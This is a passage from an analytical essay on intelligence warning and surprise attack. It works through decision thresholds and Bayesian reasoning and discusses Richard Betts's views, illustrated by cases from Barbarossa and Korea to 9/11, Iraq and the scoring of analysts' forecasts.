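| None | Any | 2% | 20% |
| Leaders 10 points less likely to respond | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Leaders 50 points less likely to respond | 20% | 11% | 26% |

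The middle row is probably closer to the usual case. The differences that Simmons and Sutter found came from the record of many warnings, not from one false alarm, and the surveys found no clear loss of response. On these figures, lost belief justifies raising the threshold for a cheap alert by about half a percentage point. It hardly changes the threshold for an expensive response, which is already high because of the money and disruption involved.

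Israel in 1973 may have been nearer the bottom row, because a handful of people made the decisions and the real attack came less than five months after the false alarm. But even a threshold of 11 percent, or 26 percent for a full call-up, wouldn't have justified waiting until the morning of 6 October, when the tanks were in place and warnings had been arriving for weeks, so the main mistake was underestimating the danger.

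Applying the higher threshold to the warning itself to protect an analyst's credibility is usually a mistake. Leaders who are told that the chance of attack is one in ten don't have to believe that an attack is coming, so they should lose little faith in the warning if none comes. Leaders who order a public call-up have more reason to worry about their credibility, since the public sees only that the army took people from their homes and no war followed.

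### Explaining a false alarm

The players in LeClerc and Joslyn's game trusted the advice more when they could see the odds behind it. Giving a probability and a time limit in advance also makes a false alarm easier to explain. An analyst who gives a 20 percent chance of war by the end of October can remind leaders in June that the forecast has four months left. The same explanation would sound like an excuse if the analyst had said only that war was likely.

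Leaders also need to know whether the danger has passed. After the spring of 1973, intelligence officers should have told Israel's leaders that they didn't know why Egypt had not attacked. Sadat might have postponed the war, been deterred or never planned to fight that month. Each explanation implied a different risk of war in the autumn, and officers had no good reason to settle on the one that supported Zeira's judgment.

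The briefing could also have listed what had not changed. The Mirages and Hunters were still in Egypt, so Israel could no longer rely on the conception. The government's directive to be ready by the end of the summer was still in force, and nothing in May had made it obsolete. When the Egyptian convoys began arriving at the canal in late September, the officers who read the reports could have asked whether this was the war they had been told to prepare for.

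## Where leaders actually set the bar, according to Richard Betts

Even a well-explained warning has to convince someone with the power to act on it. Richard Betts, who reported Elazar's complaint about the May alert, has argued since the 1970s that most warnings fail at this step. Before most of the surprise attacks that have begun major wars since 1939, the victims had substantial evidence of the coming attack, but their leaders disbelieved it or delayed their response. If Betts is right, leaders usually demand far more certainty than warning analysts think they should, and sometimes more than the consequences of error can justify.

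Betts spent most of his career in universities, but according to the Saltzman Institute's *Richard K. Betts*, he also worked for the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the US intelligence agencies. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he recalls that, during a brief period as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work, and a president has even less time.

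In that article, Betts puts most of the blame on the people who use intelligence. According to an essay on the website E-IR, he argues that collectors of information seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally make them, and decision makers make them most often. Betts still held this view nearly thirty years later, according to Dujmovic's (2007) review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* in the CIA's journal.

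### From ambiguous evidence to surprise

Reports about an army near a border can be ambiguous, either because there are too few to settle what the army is doing or because there are so many that they conflict. Analysts and leaders then rely on instinct. An analyst who sees the ambiguity clearly may write so cautious a report that a leader can find support in it for almost any policy, including the current one.

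Warning also comes by degrees. In 1980 Betts criticized other scholars for treating surprise as something that either happens or doesn't. A government may expect a war and still be wrong about the date, the place or the method. In December 1941 American leaders expected Japan to attack somewhere, but not at Pearl Harbor. When the danger grows gradually, leaders may never receive a report that obviously calls for a decision. If the estimated chance of attack rises from 5 to 8 percent one week and to 12 percent the next, they can dismiss each rise as small, even though a 2 percent chance was already enough to justify the cheap alert.

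Leaders judge each warning against what they already believe. They may have met the foreign ruler or staked their reputations on a policy that assumes peace. *Surprise Attack and Strategic Warning*, a set of seminar notes, attributes to Betts the view that leaders demand more accuracy on more important issues, even though those issues are harder to judge. The notes add that leaders often ignore a general warning if acting on it would require a major change of policy or a lot of money.

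Grabo argued the opposite, that grave dangers deserve action at lower odds. Leaders have a partial excuse, because important decisions tend to involve expensive responses. But if a response costs ten times as much as the cheap alert and the attack would do ten times as much damage, the threshold is still 2 percent. A leader who demands more proof just because the decision is important is considering the expense of the response while overlooking the damage an attack would do.

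An unconvinced leader seldom has to reject a warning outright. Asking for more evidence is easier and looks responsible. In the meantime, the government may take some precautions but delay the expensive or visible ones. When the attack comes, the government has reacted to the warning, but too little of its response is in place.

Leaders can also believe a warning and still fail to prepare. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, argues that students of surprise have paid too little attention to what happens between seeing a threat and responding to it. Leaders may think emergency measures are unnecessary. In Israel in 1973, Dayan came to expect a Syrian attack, but the generals underrated the Arab armies. In the formula's terms, Dayan had raised his estimate of p, but Israel's estimate of L was still too low. Ben-Zvi adds that a country may be unprepared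 even when its leaders think a response is feasible, desirable and necessary.

### Normal and exceptional theory

Much of the disbelief comes from assumptions that have worked well for years. In *Warning Dilemmas* (1983), Betts uses *normal theory* to mean the set of assumptions that explains how an adversary usually behaves, and *exceptional theory* to mean the explanation of why the adversary might break the pattern this time.

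Specialists learn normal theory by watching one country for years. They know that its army holds maneuvers every autumn, that its leader makes threats before negotiations, and that it has always backed down when the risks grew. Someone who relies on this knowledge will be right almost every month of a career. The American estimate of September 1962, which judged Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely, rested on a good rule of this kind, since the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles abroad.

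Normal theory leads specialists to see attacks as rare and also changes how they interpret new evidence. If the chance of attack starts at 1 percent and five separate indications arrive, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times, Bayes's rule puts the new chance at about 24 percent. A specialist who considers every indication but can explain each one as routine might treat each as only 1.1 times as likely before an attack. The same five indications would then raise the chance to just 1.6 percent, which is too low to justify even the cheap alert.

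An attacker who wants surprise has a reason to do what the victim's specialists consider out of character. The specialists' theory of how the attacker behaves may therefore be least reliable when the attacker is choosing how to strike, and their earlier record would not show this.

Whole alliances can share a normal theory. *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a magazine review of Betts's 1982 book and another on the same subject, calls the belief that the Soviet Union adhered to the American doctrine of nuclear deterrence a principal preconception of its time. NATO officials who held that belief could explain away signs of a Soviet attack by reasoning that Moscow would never risk one. Deterrence may well have worked throughout the Cold War, so the belief was not foolish, but officials could not use it to check whether deterrence was about to fail.

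### The German attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941

Stalin is the clearest example in *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts's comparison of mid-twentieth-century surprise attacks. Despite the 87 credible warnings, he kept to a normal theory that Hitler would finish the war with Britain before starting another.

Some of Stalin's doubts were reasonable. According to Weapons and Warfare, the historian David Glantz lists plausible reasons for Stalin to reject the possibility of an attack, including that many of the hints came from the British. Britain stood to gain enormously from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union and would have wanted to encourage suspicion of Hitler whether or not an invasion was coming, so its warnings were weak evidence even when true. But there was also evidence that didn't come from Britain, including the German divisions on the Soviet border and warnings from German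 deserters, who did not share Britain's motive.

Stalin's fear of provoking Germany made him much harder to persuade with evidence, because every report of German preparations also gave him a reason to be more careful not to alarm the Germans.

*The World Will Hold Its Breath* describes the result. The Germans attacked at first light on 22 June, and Moscow issued its first order to counterattack several hours after sunrise. By then the Germans were well across the border, had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians, and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. The German air force destroyed Soviet planes on the ground and bombed cities from Murmansk to Sevastopol. By the afternoon the frontier defenses had broken.

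Stalin could have protected much of what was lost without mobilizing. Mobilization is hard to tell from preparation for an attack, so it might have provoked Germany if Germany had still been undecided. Spreading out aircraft and moving soldiers out of their barracks would have been less alarming. Preparing to blow up the border bridges would have strongly signaled that the Soviets did not plan to attack, since their army would have needed the bridges to advance. Stalin seems to have treated these very different measures as equally provocative, and so required a level of proof for even the mildest that made sense, at most, for mobilization.

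The case fits every step of Betts's account, but it may be atypical. Few governments depend so completely on the beliefs of one man whose subordinates are afraid to contradict him, so a general theory should give more weight to other cases.

### The North Korean attack, June 1950

The Korean case is harder to judge. By June 1950, after a year of alarms that had turned out to be maneuvers, an official who heard one more report had no obvious way to tell that it was different. The publisher's description of *Surprise Attack* is therefore too strong when it includes the Korean War among the cases full of missed opportunities to react to "unmistakable warnings."

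American officials also had a normal theory. They assumed that North Korea would attack only with Moscow's approval, and that Moscow would not risk a war with the United States over Korea. The first assumption was right and the second was nearly right. Soviet documents released decades later show that Stalin withheld his approval until April 1950, mainly because he feared American intervention, and he was still worried about it when the war began. The theory therefore gave the correct forecast for most of the year in which analysts were warning of an attack. It failed when Stalin changed his mind, which officials in Washington could hardly have observed.

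The United States also feared that its own ally would start a war, whereas Stalin had feared provoking the enemy. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, talked openly of uniting the country by force, and Washington withheld tanks and other heavy weapons partly because it feared he would march north. The United States had withdrawn its last combat troops in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech that left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter in Asia. The speech caused panic in Seoul, but the same Soviet documents suggest that it had little effect on communist planning.

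By late June, even a perfect warning would have been of limited use. An alert on 24 June might have put South Korean soldiers in their positions, but they would still have had no tanks to face North Korea's. In the formula, q was low because of decisions the United States had made months earlier about troops and weapons. Those decisions required only a judgment that an attack was possible within a year or two, which analysts had provided. This supports a narrower version of Betts's claim. American leaders were not obviously wrong to doubt any particular report, but they had done little that would have helped regardless of when the attack came.

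### Why Betts rejects a permanently lower bar

Betts rejects *worst-case analysis* as a general remedy for leaders who are too slow to believe warnings. He argues that telling everyone to assume the worst is expensive, can provoke the other side and soon loses credibility.

In the base-rate example of 10,000 tense situations, the total loss was 10,000 with no alerts and about 6,100 with the cheap alert after each alarm. A government that assumed the worst would order the alert in all 10,000 situations. It would spend 10,000 on alerts and still lose 5,000 in the attacks, for a total of 15,000, which is more than it would lose by never reacting.

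Going on alert in every dispute would also increase the mutual fear that Schelling described, and could provoke the attack it was meant to guard against.

Credibility suffers because people stop distinguishing one alarm from another. According to the E-IR essay, when agencies treat every threat as serious, all threats become equal and sensitivity to the real ones declines. If a report describes an attack as likely in quiet and dangerous months alike, it doesn't help a leader tell them apart and should not change the leader's estimate. Leaders would be sensible to ignore such reports, but they would also miss the one that was right.

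None of this counts against assuming the worst where the assumption is cheap, as it would have been for Patton's small group of officers.

### Why reorganizing the agencies is not enough

Governments usually respond to a surprise by reorganizing the intelligence services, but Betts doubts that this helps much. After the 1973 war, the historian Avi Shlaim listed six proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence, including a special adviser to the prime minister and a central unit for evaluating reports. In a footnote, Betts matches each proposal with an American institution or practice and notes that US intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

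Changing what leaders read produces similar disappointments. The Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s complained that decision makers preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973, officials did the opposite and disregarded warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule favoring either kind of report would have made one of these failures more likely.

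Another popular idea is *multiple advocacy*, in which officials with different views argue their cases before the leader. Betts objects that this works only if the advocates are roughly equal in influence, competence and bargaining skill, which nobody can arrange. Even if they were equal, the process would strengthen mistaken arguments along with accurate ones, and a leader who is not an expert would struggle to choose between them. Colleagues can discount the arguments of a *devil's advocate* because they know that person's job is to argue against the prevailing view. They may also grow less attentive to people who sincerely disagree.

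Reforms also decay. They take time and money, and officials drop them when they see no practical benefit. Since attacks are rare, a reform designed to detect them may go many years without showing a benefit.

### What Betts recommends instead

Betts would still make small improvements, starting with the person who brings intelligence to the president. His ideal director of central intelligence would be a professional analyst and a skilled politician, able to explain why agencies disagree and to press an unusual view on a busy president. He also expects intelligence officers to make sure leaders can't ignore unwelcome news, which he calls "grabbing the lapels." This depends on finding an unusual person and on a president who will give that person time. Betts would also like leaders to examine their own preconceptions, but he admits that most have neither the time nor the interest.

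Dujmovic reports that Betts would correct for normal theory by including in any major estimate the views of a generalist known for "exceptional thinking," who would argue that the pattern is about to break. Specialists would still write most of the estimate, since they are right most of the time.

Giving even a little weight to a generalist's estimate can change a decision. In the example of the five indications, the specialist put the chance of attack at 1.6 percent, while a generalist who did not share the specialist's assumptions would have put it at 24 percent. A leader who gave the specialist's estimate nine tenths of the weight and the generalist's one tenth would arrive at about 4 percent. That is enough to justify the low-cost alert, but far below the 20 percent needed for a response that costs ten times as much.

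The proposal's weakness is that a generalist who argues for a break in every estimate is hard to tell from a devil's advocate. Betts's own objection to devil's advocates would then apply, and readers would learn to skip the generalist's pages. The proposal is more likely to work if the generalist is free to agree with the specialists and does so in most quiet months.

The CIA veteran Jack Davis proposed instead that the whole government, not only its intelligence agencies, should be responsible for strategic warning, with policy officials working alongside analysts. This fits Betts's diagnosis, because officials may be slower to dismiss a judgment they helped reach. But it could also bring their preconceptions into the estimate earlier, where outsiders would find them harder to notice.

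Betts's most useful advice is about defenses rather than intelligence. A country that expects its leaders to respond late should prepare forces that can cope with a late response. *Surprise Attack* applies this to the defense of Western Europe. Betts thought the United States would probably deter a direct Soviet attack, but that the danger was serious enough to deserve painstaking study. One solution, which he thought Moscow had chosen, is to keep more forces than the defense requires, so that enough survive a surprise. A country without such a surplus has to make sure its forces can get into action when it needs them.

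Such preparations reduce the loss, L. Suppose that aircraft shelters and supplies stored near the front reduce it from 100 to 40, and that an alert still avoids half of the remaining loss. The alert now saves 20 instead of 50, so its threshold rises from 2 percent to 5. Leaders can require stronger evidence before ordering an alert, because failing to order one when it is needed now does less harm. In the 10,000 situations, the total loss falls from about 6,100 to about 2,800, even though the service's warnings have not improved. The preparations are worthwhile if they cost less than 3,300 over the same period.

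Permanent defenses have another advantage over an alert: nobody has to order them in a crisis. A government can build shelters in a quiet year, when it has time to argue about the cost. Such defenses may also worry a rival less than a sudden alert, although a rival who fears attack may suspect that a country is protecting its aircraft so it can strike first and survive the reply.

No defense will stop every surprise, and Betts ends *Analysis, War, and Decision* by recommending a tolerance for disaster. He means that failures are natural and that a government shouldn't dismantle its intelligence services after each one. This is reasonable advice about blame, but a government still has to decide how much disaster to tolerate and how much to give up to prevent the rest. Betts was little more hopeful in *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), a collection of essays on the American agencies, where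 he could not confidently forecast that analysis would matter more to policymakers than it had in the past.

### What the failures leave out

Betts's evidence comes largely from attacks that succeeded, which may make leaders look worse than they are. *Early Warning Revisited* notes that researchers have studied surprise mainly through intelligence failures.

Studying only the attacks that happened can be very misleading. A historian who looked at just the 100 attacks in the base-rate example would find that 90 of them came after a warning, and might conclude that leaders should believe warnings. But each alarm meant only a 15 percent chance of attack. If the only available response was justified only when that chance reached 20 percent, leaders would have been right to hold back every time. The historian would then have 90 cases of surprise despite warning, even though the leaders had not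 made a mistake in any of them.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) finds two propositions in Betts's work: that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, and that failures are inevitable. The first is less damning than it sounds, because a large intelligence service receives so many reports that some will fit almost any event afterwards. To show that leaders set the bar too high, a critic has to establish that the evidence they had at the time was strong enough to justify something they could have done. Stalin had enough evidence to justify action on the bridges and the aircraft. It is much less clear whether Washington had enough to justify action in June 1950.

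Betts was aware of part of the problem. In 1980 he complained that scholars derived their theories from single cases, and he compared many. But comparing many successful attacks still leaves out the crises that ended without an attack.

Ariel Levite, another scholar of surprise, challenged Betts's account with a rival one in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, and Betts replied in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). Whether Betts is right depends partly on what counts as a warning. Nearly every victim of a surprise attack had some report that pointed the right way, but far fewer had information good enough to act on. American codebreakers learned enough about Japan's plan to attack Midway in June 1942 for the navy to have aircraft carriers waiting. The United States had no comparable information about Pearl Harbor six months earlier, so the different outcomes do not necessarily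 show that leaders had become more willing to listen.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that governments prevented. He concluded that governments prevented attacks when they had precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision makers who were receptive to it, not because they had better analysis or more imagination. General warnings were often available before the successful attacks too, but they did not lead to effective action.

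Dahl's argument can support Betts, although it looks like a rebuttal because it puts much of the emphasis back on collecting information. If leaders act only when they know roughly who will attack, where and when, strategic warning will seldom be specific enough to persuade them. The two writers differ more about the remedy. Dahl wants intelligence good enough to meet the standard leaders actually apply, while Betts wants defenses that will hold when intelligence falls short.

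The attacks of 11 September 2001 can be used to support both Betts's theory that leaders hear warnings and delay, and the view that the warnings were not specific enough. According to the E-IR essay, Presidents Clinton and Bush and their senior advisers understood the threat from Osama bin Laden, and the president's intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001 described likely targets and methods. But the cabinet did not meet to consider a draft of a new al-Qaeda policy until 4 September. The government had increased its vigilance before the millennium celebrations but did not do so again that summer. Yet nobody had given leaders the date or the flights, and Dujmovic reports that Betts himself thought the main intelligence failure was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information."

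The two explanations are compatible. Precise information might have prompted even reluctant leaders to act, and more willing leaders might have tightened airport security on the vague information available. The response also depends on who receives the warning. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, but warnings of terrorism inside the United States often go to law enforcement officials, who have to build cases for court. They may set aside anything that would not help prove a case, and so apply something like a criminal standard of proof to a decision about prevention.

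Dahl's successes may be as unrepresentative as Betts's failures. When police stop a plot because of a precise tip, they can point to arrests and captured explosives, but a vague warning that deters an attacker looks like a false alarm. A researcher who collects known successes will therefore overestimate how often success depended on precise intelligence.

Even if precise warning works best, a government can't count on receiving it. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. Leaders who believe that an unambiguous warning will come have a reason to wait for it before acting. A defense plan triggered by such a warning should therefore also specify what forces will do if the first unambiguous sign is the attack itself.

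## Why the bar for warning rises before an attack and falls after one

Analysts know that leaders want proof, and many write with that in mind. In Grabo's experience, intelligence agencies warned too little before an attack, although people new to the field often told her that agencies must issue needless warnings to be on the safe side. Analysts were admired for staying calm, avoiding strong adjectives and playing things down, sometimes so much that readers had to guess they were being warned. After an attack, the same agencies would pass on almost anything.

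### What analysts risk by warning

Grabo attributes most of this caution to the fear of being wrong. Predicting an attack that never comes is a visible mistake, but an analyst who stays silent before a real one can say there wasn't enough evidence, which is hard to disprove. Grabo expected that failing to give a firm warning would probably not hurt people's careers. Colleagues who were willing to commit themselves in conversation would add a "possibly" or two when they had to write the same opinion down.

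The calculation used for the costs of an alert also applies to blame. Let F be the blame for a false alarm, M the blame for staying silent before an attack, and p the probability of attack. The expected blame is (1 − p) × F for warning and p × M for staying silent. An analyst who cared about nothing but blame would warn only when p was above F / (F + M).

| Blame for a false alarm | Blame for silence before an attack | Analyst warns above |
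|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 49 | 2% |

Only the last row matches the government's own threshold for the cheap alert. If Grabo is right about careers, analysts apply the top row's threshold in a quiet year and move down the table when a disaster makes silence the worse mistake, even if the evidence about the adversary hasn't changed.

She also writes that a failure to warn of an attack is always noticed and is the kind of failure most likely to lead to an investigation, which seems to contradict her point about careers. Both are probably true, because investigators blame the agency for a missed attack and everyone who kept quiet shares that blame, while the person who raises a false alarm takes the blame alone. Successful warnings earn little credit to offset either risk. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002) reports that neither the CIA's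 analytic branch nor its critics kept a scorecard of strategic warnings that had worked.

Analysts also guess what leaders will do, and hold back when they think a warning would be pointless or unwelcome. Grabo believes the warnings about North Korea in the spring of 1950 were so restrained partly because intelligence officers thought the United States wouldn't respond to an attack. President Truman committed American forces within a week of the invasion.

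### When a dangerous response deserves more proof

"The more serious or dangerous the action," Grabo writes, the more proof an official is likely to want. The rule that higher stakes lower the bar applies to the harm an attack would do, while the risk of responding raises the threshold for acting. The worst crises usually involve both a severe attack and a risky response.

If an attack would be ten times as bad as in the example of the cheap alert, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If the alert also has a 10 percent chance of starting a war as bad as the attack, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. An official is therefore right to ask for much stronger evidence in the second case.

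Cuba in 1962 was a situation of this kind. Grabo argues that even if the September estimate had called Soviet missiles likely or nearly certain, President Kennedy could not have confronted Moscow without hard evidence, because he had to justify himself to the American public and the rest of the world. Proof raised his own estimate of the danger. It also raised q, the share of the loss that the response would avoid, because allies who have seen photographs are more likely to support a blockade, and a blockade with support is more likely to work. Reconnaissance flights, however, needed no public case and could supply the proof.

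The demand for proof is harder to defend when the response would only be awkward, because embarrassment does little harm compared with an unprepared army. Grabo found officials most receptive to early, tenuous warnings when they could take a small step, such as a diplomatic approach, without much risk. They were least receptive when the danger seemed remote and acting on it meant changing a policy they had recently adopted.

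Analysts also do harm when they apply the official's standard on the official's behalf. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of attack is 30 percent, and a response is worth ordering above 20 percent. Because the response is risky, the analyst softens the report to "possible." The official reads that as about 10 percent and does nothing. The analyst and the official have both counted the risk of responding.

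Grabo quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who suspected something similar in the Cuban estimate. On 22 August John McCone, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy privately that he suspected missiles were coming, but Kennedy put this down to McCone being a hawk. On 13 September Kennedy declared that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba and committed his administration to act if any appeared. Six days later the agencies approved an estimate that a deployment was unlikely. Allison thought they had understood what the opposite conclusion would mean for the president. They may have, but when the CIA later replayed the estimate, it reached the same judgment from the evidence alone.

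### Czechoslovakia and then Romania

Lack of evidence explains much less of the failure to warn of the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The agencies knew by early August that most of the invasion force was in place, yet they reported only that the Soviet Union could invade. Afterwards Grabo asked a supervisor she considered very competent why they had been unable to call an invasion even probable. He said they had been afraid of being wrong, and she agreed.

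This is one officer's explanation, given in hindsight. Grabo also suspects that many officials saw no reason to alarm anyone because they thought a NATO alert might do more harm than good. NATO was not going to fight for Czechoslovakia, so an alert would have saved very little and might have started something worse. But leaders could have used a judgment that invasion was probable to prepare their diplomacy, or simply to avoid being surprised, without moving any troops.

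After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, some of the people who had been least willing to believe the signs of it became the most worried about Romania, and stayed worried for some time, although the Soviet Union was not even moving extra forces into neighboring Hungary. Grabo thinks the agencies would have judged Soviet intentions far more firmly if the same atmosphere had existed before August.

Some increase in concern was justified, since Moscow had just shown that it would invade an ally. The mistake was to let this outweigh the absence of a troop buildup. Suppose the invasion of Czechoslovakia raised the chance of a move on Romania from 2 percent to 10. If analysts had a 90 percent chance of seeing a buildup before a real invasion, and a 5 percent chance of seeing an apparent buildup when no invasion was coming, then seeing none would lower the chance of an invasion to about 1 percent.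 That might justify watching the border more closely, but it would not justify assuming the worst.

Grabo saw a similar drop in standards at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when supervisors sent the White House fragments of information that even the analysts couldn't interpret. In such periods, she notes, a common report is that there is no evidence X will attack Y, but that X could do so with little warning. That is true of most armed neighbors most of the time, so it gives a leader no reason to worry about one more than another.

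### From 11 September to Iraq

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused American intelligence of failing to "connect the dots." In October 2002, the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003, but searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons, and critics accused the agencies of drawing connections the evidence didn't support.

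The first mistake probably contributed to the second, but the agencies had older reasons to fear underestimating Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they had assumed that Iraq would make material for a bomb by the fastest route, but it secretly chose a slower one. Moretti, in *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*, describes the 2002 estimate as an overcorrection for that error. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later the defense secretary, complained that analysts had often been years late in noticing dangerous weapons programs. According to Davis's summary of its report, the commission wanted analysts to work out the consequences of the more alarming possibilities until they could rule them out. This is good advice about what to investigate, but being unable to rule out a possibility doesn't make it likely.

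Political pressure is another explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that the pressure on intelligence about Iraq in 2002 appeared to have been unusually intense. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) recounts similar disputes over who was to blame for the failures before September 2001 and over Iraq. Critics disagreed about whether the agencies had stayed silent before the attacks or the White House had ignored them, and about whether the agencies had exaggerated the threat from Iraq on their own or because the White House pushed them. A lower standard of proof and political pressure would both have made the estimate too alarming, so the estimate alone can't show how much each contributed.

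Betts compared the two cases in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007), an article he adapted from a chapter of *Enemies of Intelligence*. The book traces both errors largely to poor collection, though Betts adds that when a government won't pay for defenses after "ample but imperfect warning," the policy has failed at least as much as the intelligence. He is more forgiving of the Iraq analysts than most critics are. He accepts that they were wrong but calls theirs "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available" (quoted in a review of the book, The American Interest, 2007).

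Betts is right that a reasonable estimate can turn out to be wrong. An event that analysts give a 75 percent chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time. His defense works better for the estimate's conclusion than for the confidence with which the government used it. Pfiffner writes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that the evidence was ambiguous and incomplete, yet the administration claimed a certainty that the evidence did not support.

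### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported an explicit attempt to lower the bar after 11 September. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, he describes a briefing in the White House Situation Room in November 2001. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Vice President Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney answered that even a 1 percent chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda develop a bomb called for the same response as "a certainty." He added that the response mattered, not "finding a preponderance of evidence."

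Cheney was right that a government should not wait for a preponderance of evidence, the civil court's standard of more likely than not, before it investigates a possible terrorist bomb. At a 1 percent chance, it should already be questioning the scientists and checking that Pakistan's nuclear material is secure. But he was wrong to treat that chance as a certainty. A government facing fifty unrelated threats of 1 percent each should expect half a disaster on average. If it treats each one as certain, it prepares for fifty and cannot tell which deserves its attention first.

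In practice nobody could apply such a rule consistently. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) objects that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that the administration plainly did not respond to every threat of that size. It reads the doctrine as a justification for ignoring unwelcome analysis. Suskind's description supports this reading. He says in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the official standard. In *Who's Counting*, the mathematician Paulos (2006) quotes Suskind's remark that the bar for evidence was so low that "the word itself almost didn't apply."

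According to Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind reports that Cheney extended the reasoning to Saddam Hussein. One remark in a closed meeting can't show how much that reasoning influenced the decision to invade. In public, the administration argued that Iraq had the weapons, not that a 1 percent chance of them was enough for war. Officials who privately needed little evidence still had to persuade a public that wanted much more, which gave them a reason to overstate what they had.

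### Who had to prove what about Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. The burden of proof was on Iraq, and sanctions would continue until it showed that it had complied. This was a *rule-out standard*, under which safeguards apply unless someone can show that a danger is absent. It was a fair rule for a government that had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors.

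Iraq never met the burden of proof. In late 1998 UN inspectors listed weapons capabilities that remained unaccounted for, and Iraq's declaration of December 2002 still did not fully explain them. Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* quotes Bruce Blair of the Center for Defense Information, a research group that had given the war little support. Blair argued that leaders could understandably start with a strong presumption of guilt given Iraq's history, and that the conclusions they drew from it were reasonable under Bayes's rule.

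How strongly Iraq's incomplete weapons declaration suggested hidden weapons depends on how likely Iraq would have been to submit one if it had no weapons. Suppose the chance of hidden weapons is 50 percent before the declaration, and a government hiding weapons has a 90 percent chance of submitting an incomplete one. If a government without weapons has only a 10 percent chance of doing the same, an incomplete declaration raises the chance of hidden weapons to 90 percent. But a government without weapons may have lost its records, or may want its neighbors to stay afraid of it. If that makes an incomplete declaration 60 percent likely, the chance of hidden weapons rises only to 60 percent. Moretti writes that Saddam Hussein's secrecy seemed so self-defeating that few analysts, if any, looked for a reason other than hidden weapons.

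The items missing in 1998 were already a large part of the reason to presume guilt, so an analyst who started from that presumption could not count their absence from the 2002 declaration as new evidence.

Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed was a good reason to keep inspecting. It was much weaker evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons, and justifying a war required evidence that it did. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, so the alternative to war was to continue inspections.

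Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the loss is 100 if Iraq has the weapons and nobody acts. Inspections cost 1 and would avoid half the loss, while a war costs 40 and would avoid 90 percent of it. Inspections are worthwhile if the chance of weapons is above 2 percent. Compared with doing nothing, war is worthwhile above 44 percent. Compared with inspections, war costs an extra 39 to save at most an extra 40, so it is better only above about 98 percent. If the war costs 60, it is worse than inspections even if the weapons are certainly there.

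The costs were not well understood either. *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures* argues that the more serious intelligence failures came after 11 September, including systematic underestimates of the money and troops the war would need. As a result, Congress did not give the war the debate it warranted. The president's advisers also had no obvious occasion to compare the options. Pfiffner found that President Bush never explicitly addressed whether to go to war in a formal meeting of the cabinet or the National Security Council.

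### Scoring forecasts instead of punishing mistakes

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call the pattern "accountability ping-pong." Critics attack an agency for missing a danger, so it lowers its threshold for raising an alarm. It then gets a reputation for false alarms and raises the threshold again, until it misses another danger. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), they add that unless accountability changes what analysts know or how they think, it can only change the mix of missed dangers and false alarms.

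Swinging between strict and loose cut-offs itself increases losses. In the example of 10,000 tense situations, the total loss was about 6,100 at the best of the four cut-offs, 7,900 at the strictest and 6,800 at the loosest. A service that spent half its time at each extreme would lose about 7,350, even though its analysts were as good as ever. After a failure, an agency should lower its cut-off if it really is too high, but a single missed attack is poor evidence of that, since even a service with the best cut-off will miss some.

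Agencies can also protect themselves by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invented a typical forecast that North Korea would continue as before, but with "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" in either direction. Its author could claim to have been right whether the regime did nothing new, attacked Seoul or opened up its economy. They regard such vagueness as a sensible response to bad incentives, because nobody can hold an analyst to a forecast that fits every outcome.

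Their remedy is to have analysts attach numerical probabilities to large numbers of clearly defined events, and to score the forecasts over long periods. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes the chance of an invasion is 20 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Saying 50 percent to get a leader's attention would raise it to 0.25, and saying zero to avoid alarm would raise it to 0.20.

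This would also have made it safer for an analyst to call the invasion of Czechoslovakia probable. If an analyst had put it at 70 percent and the Soviet army had not invaded, the forecast would have scored a poor 0.49. Over 200 forecasts, that would have added about 0.0025 to the analyst's average score.

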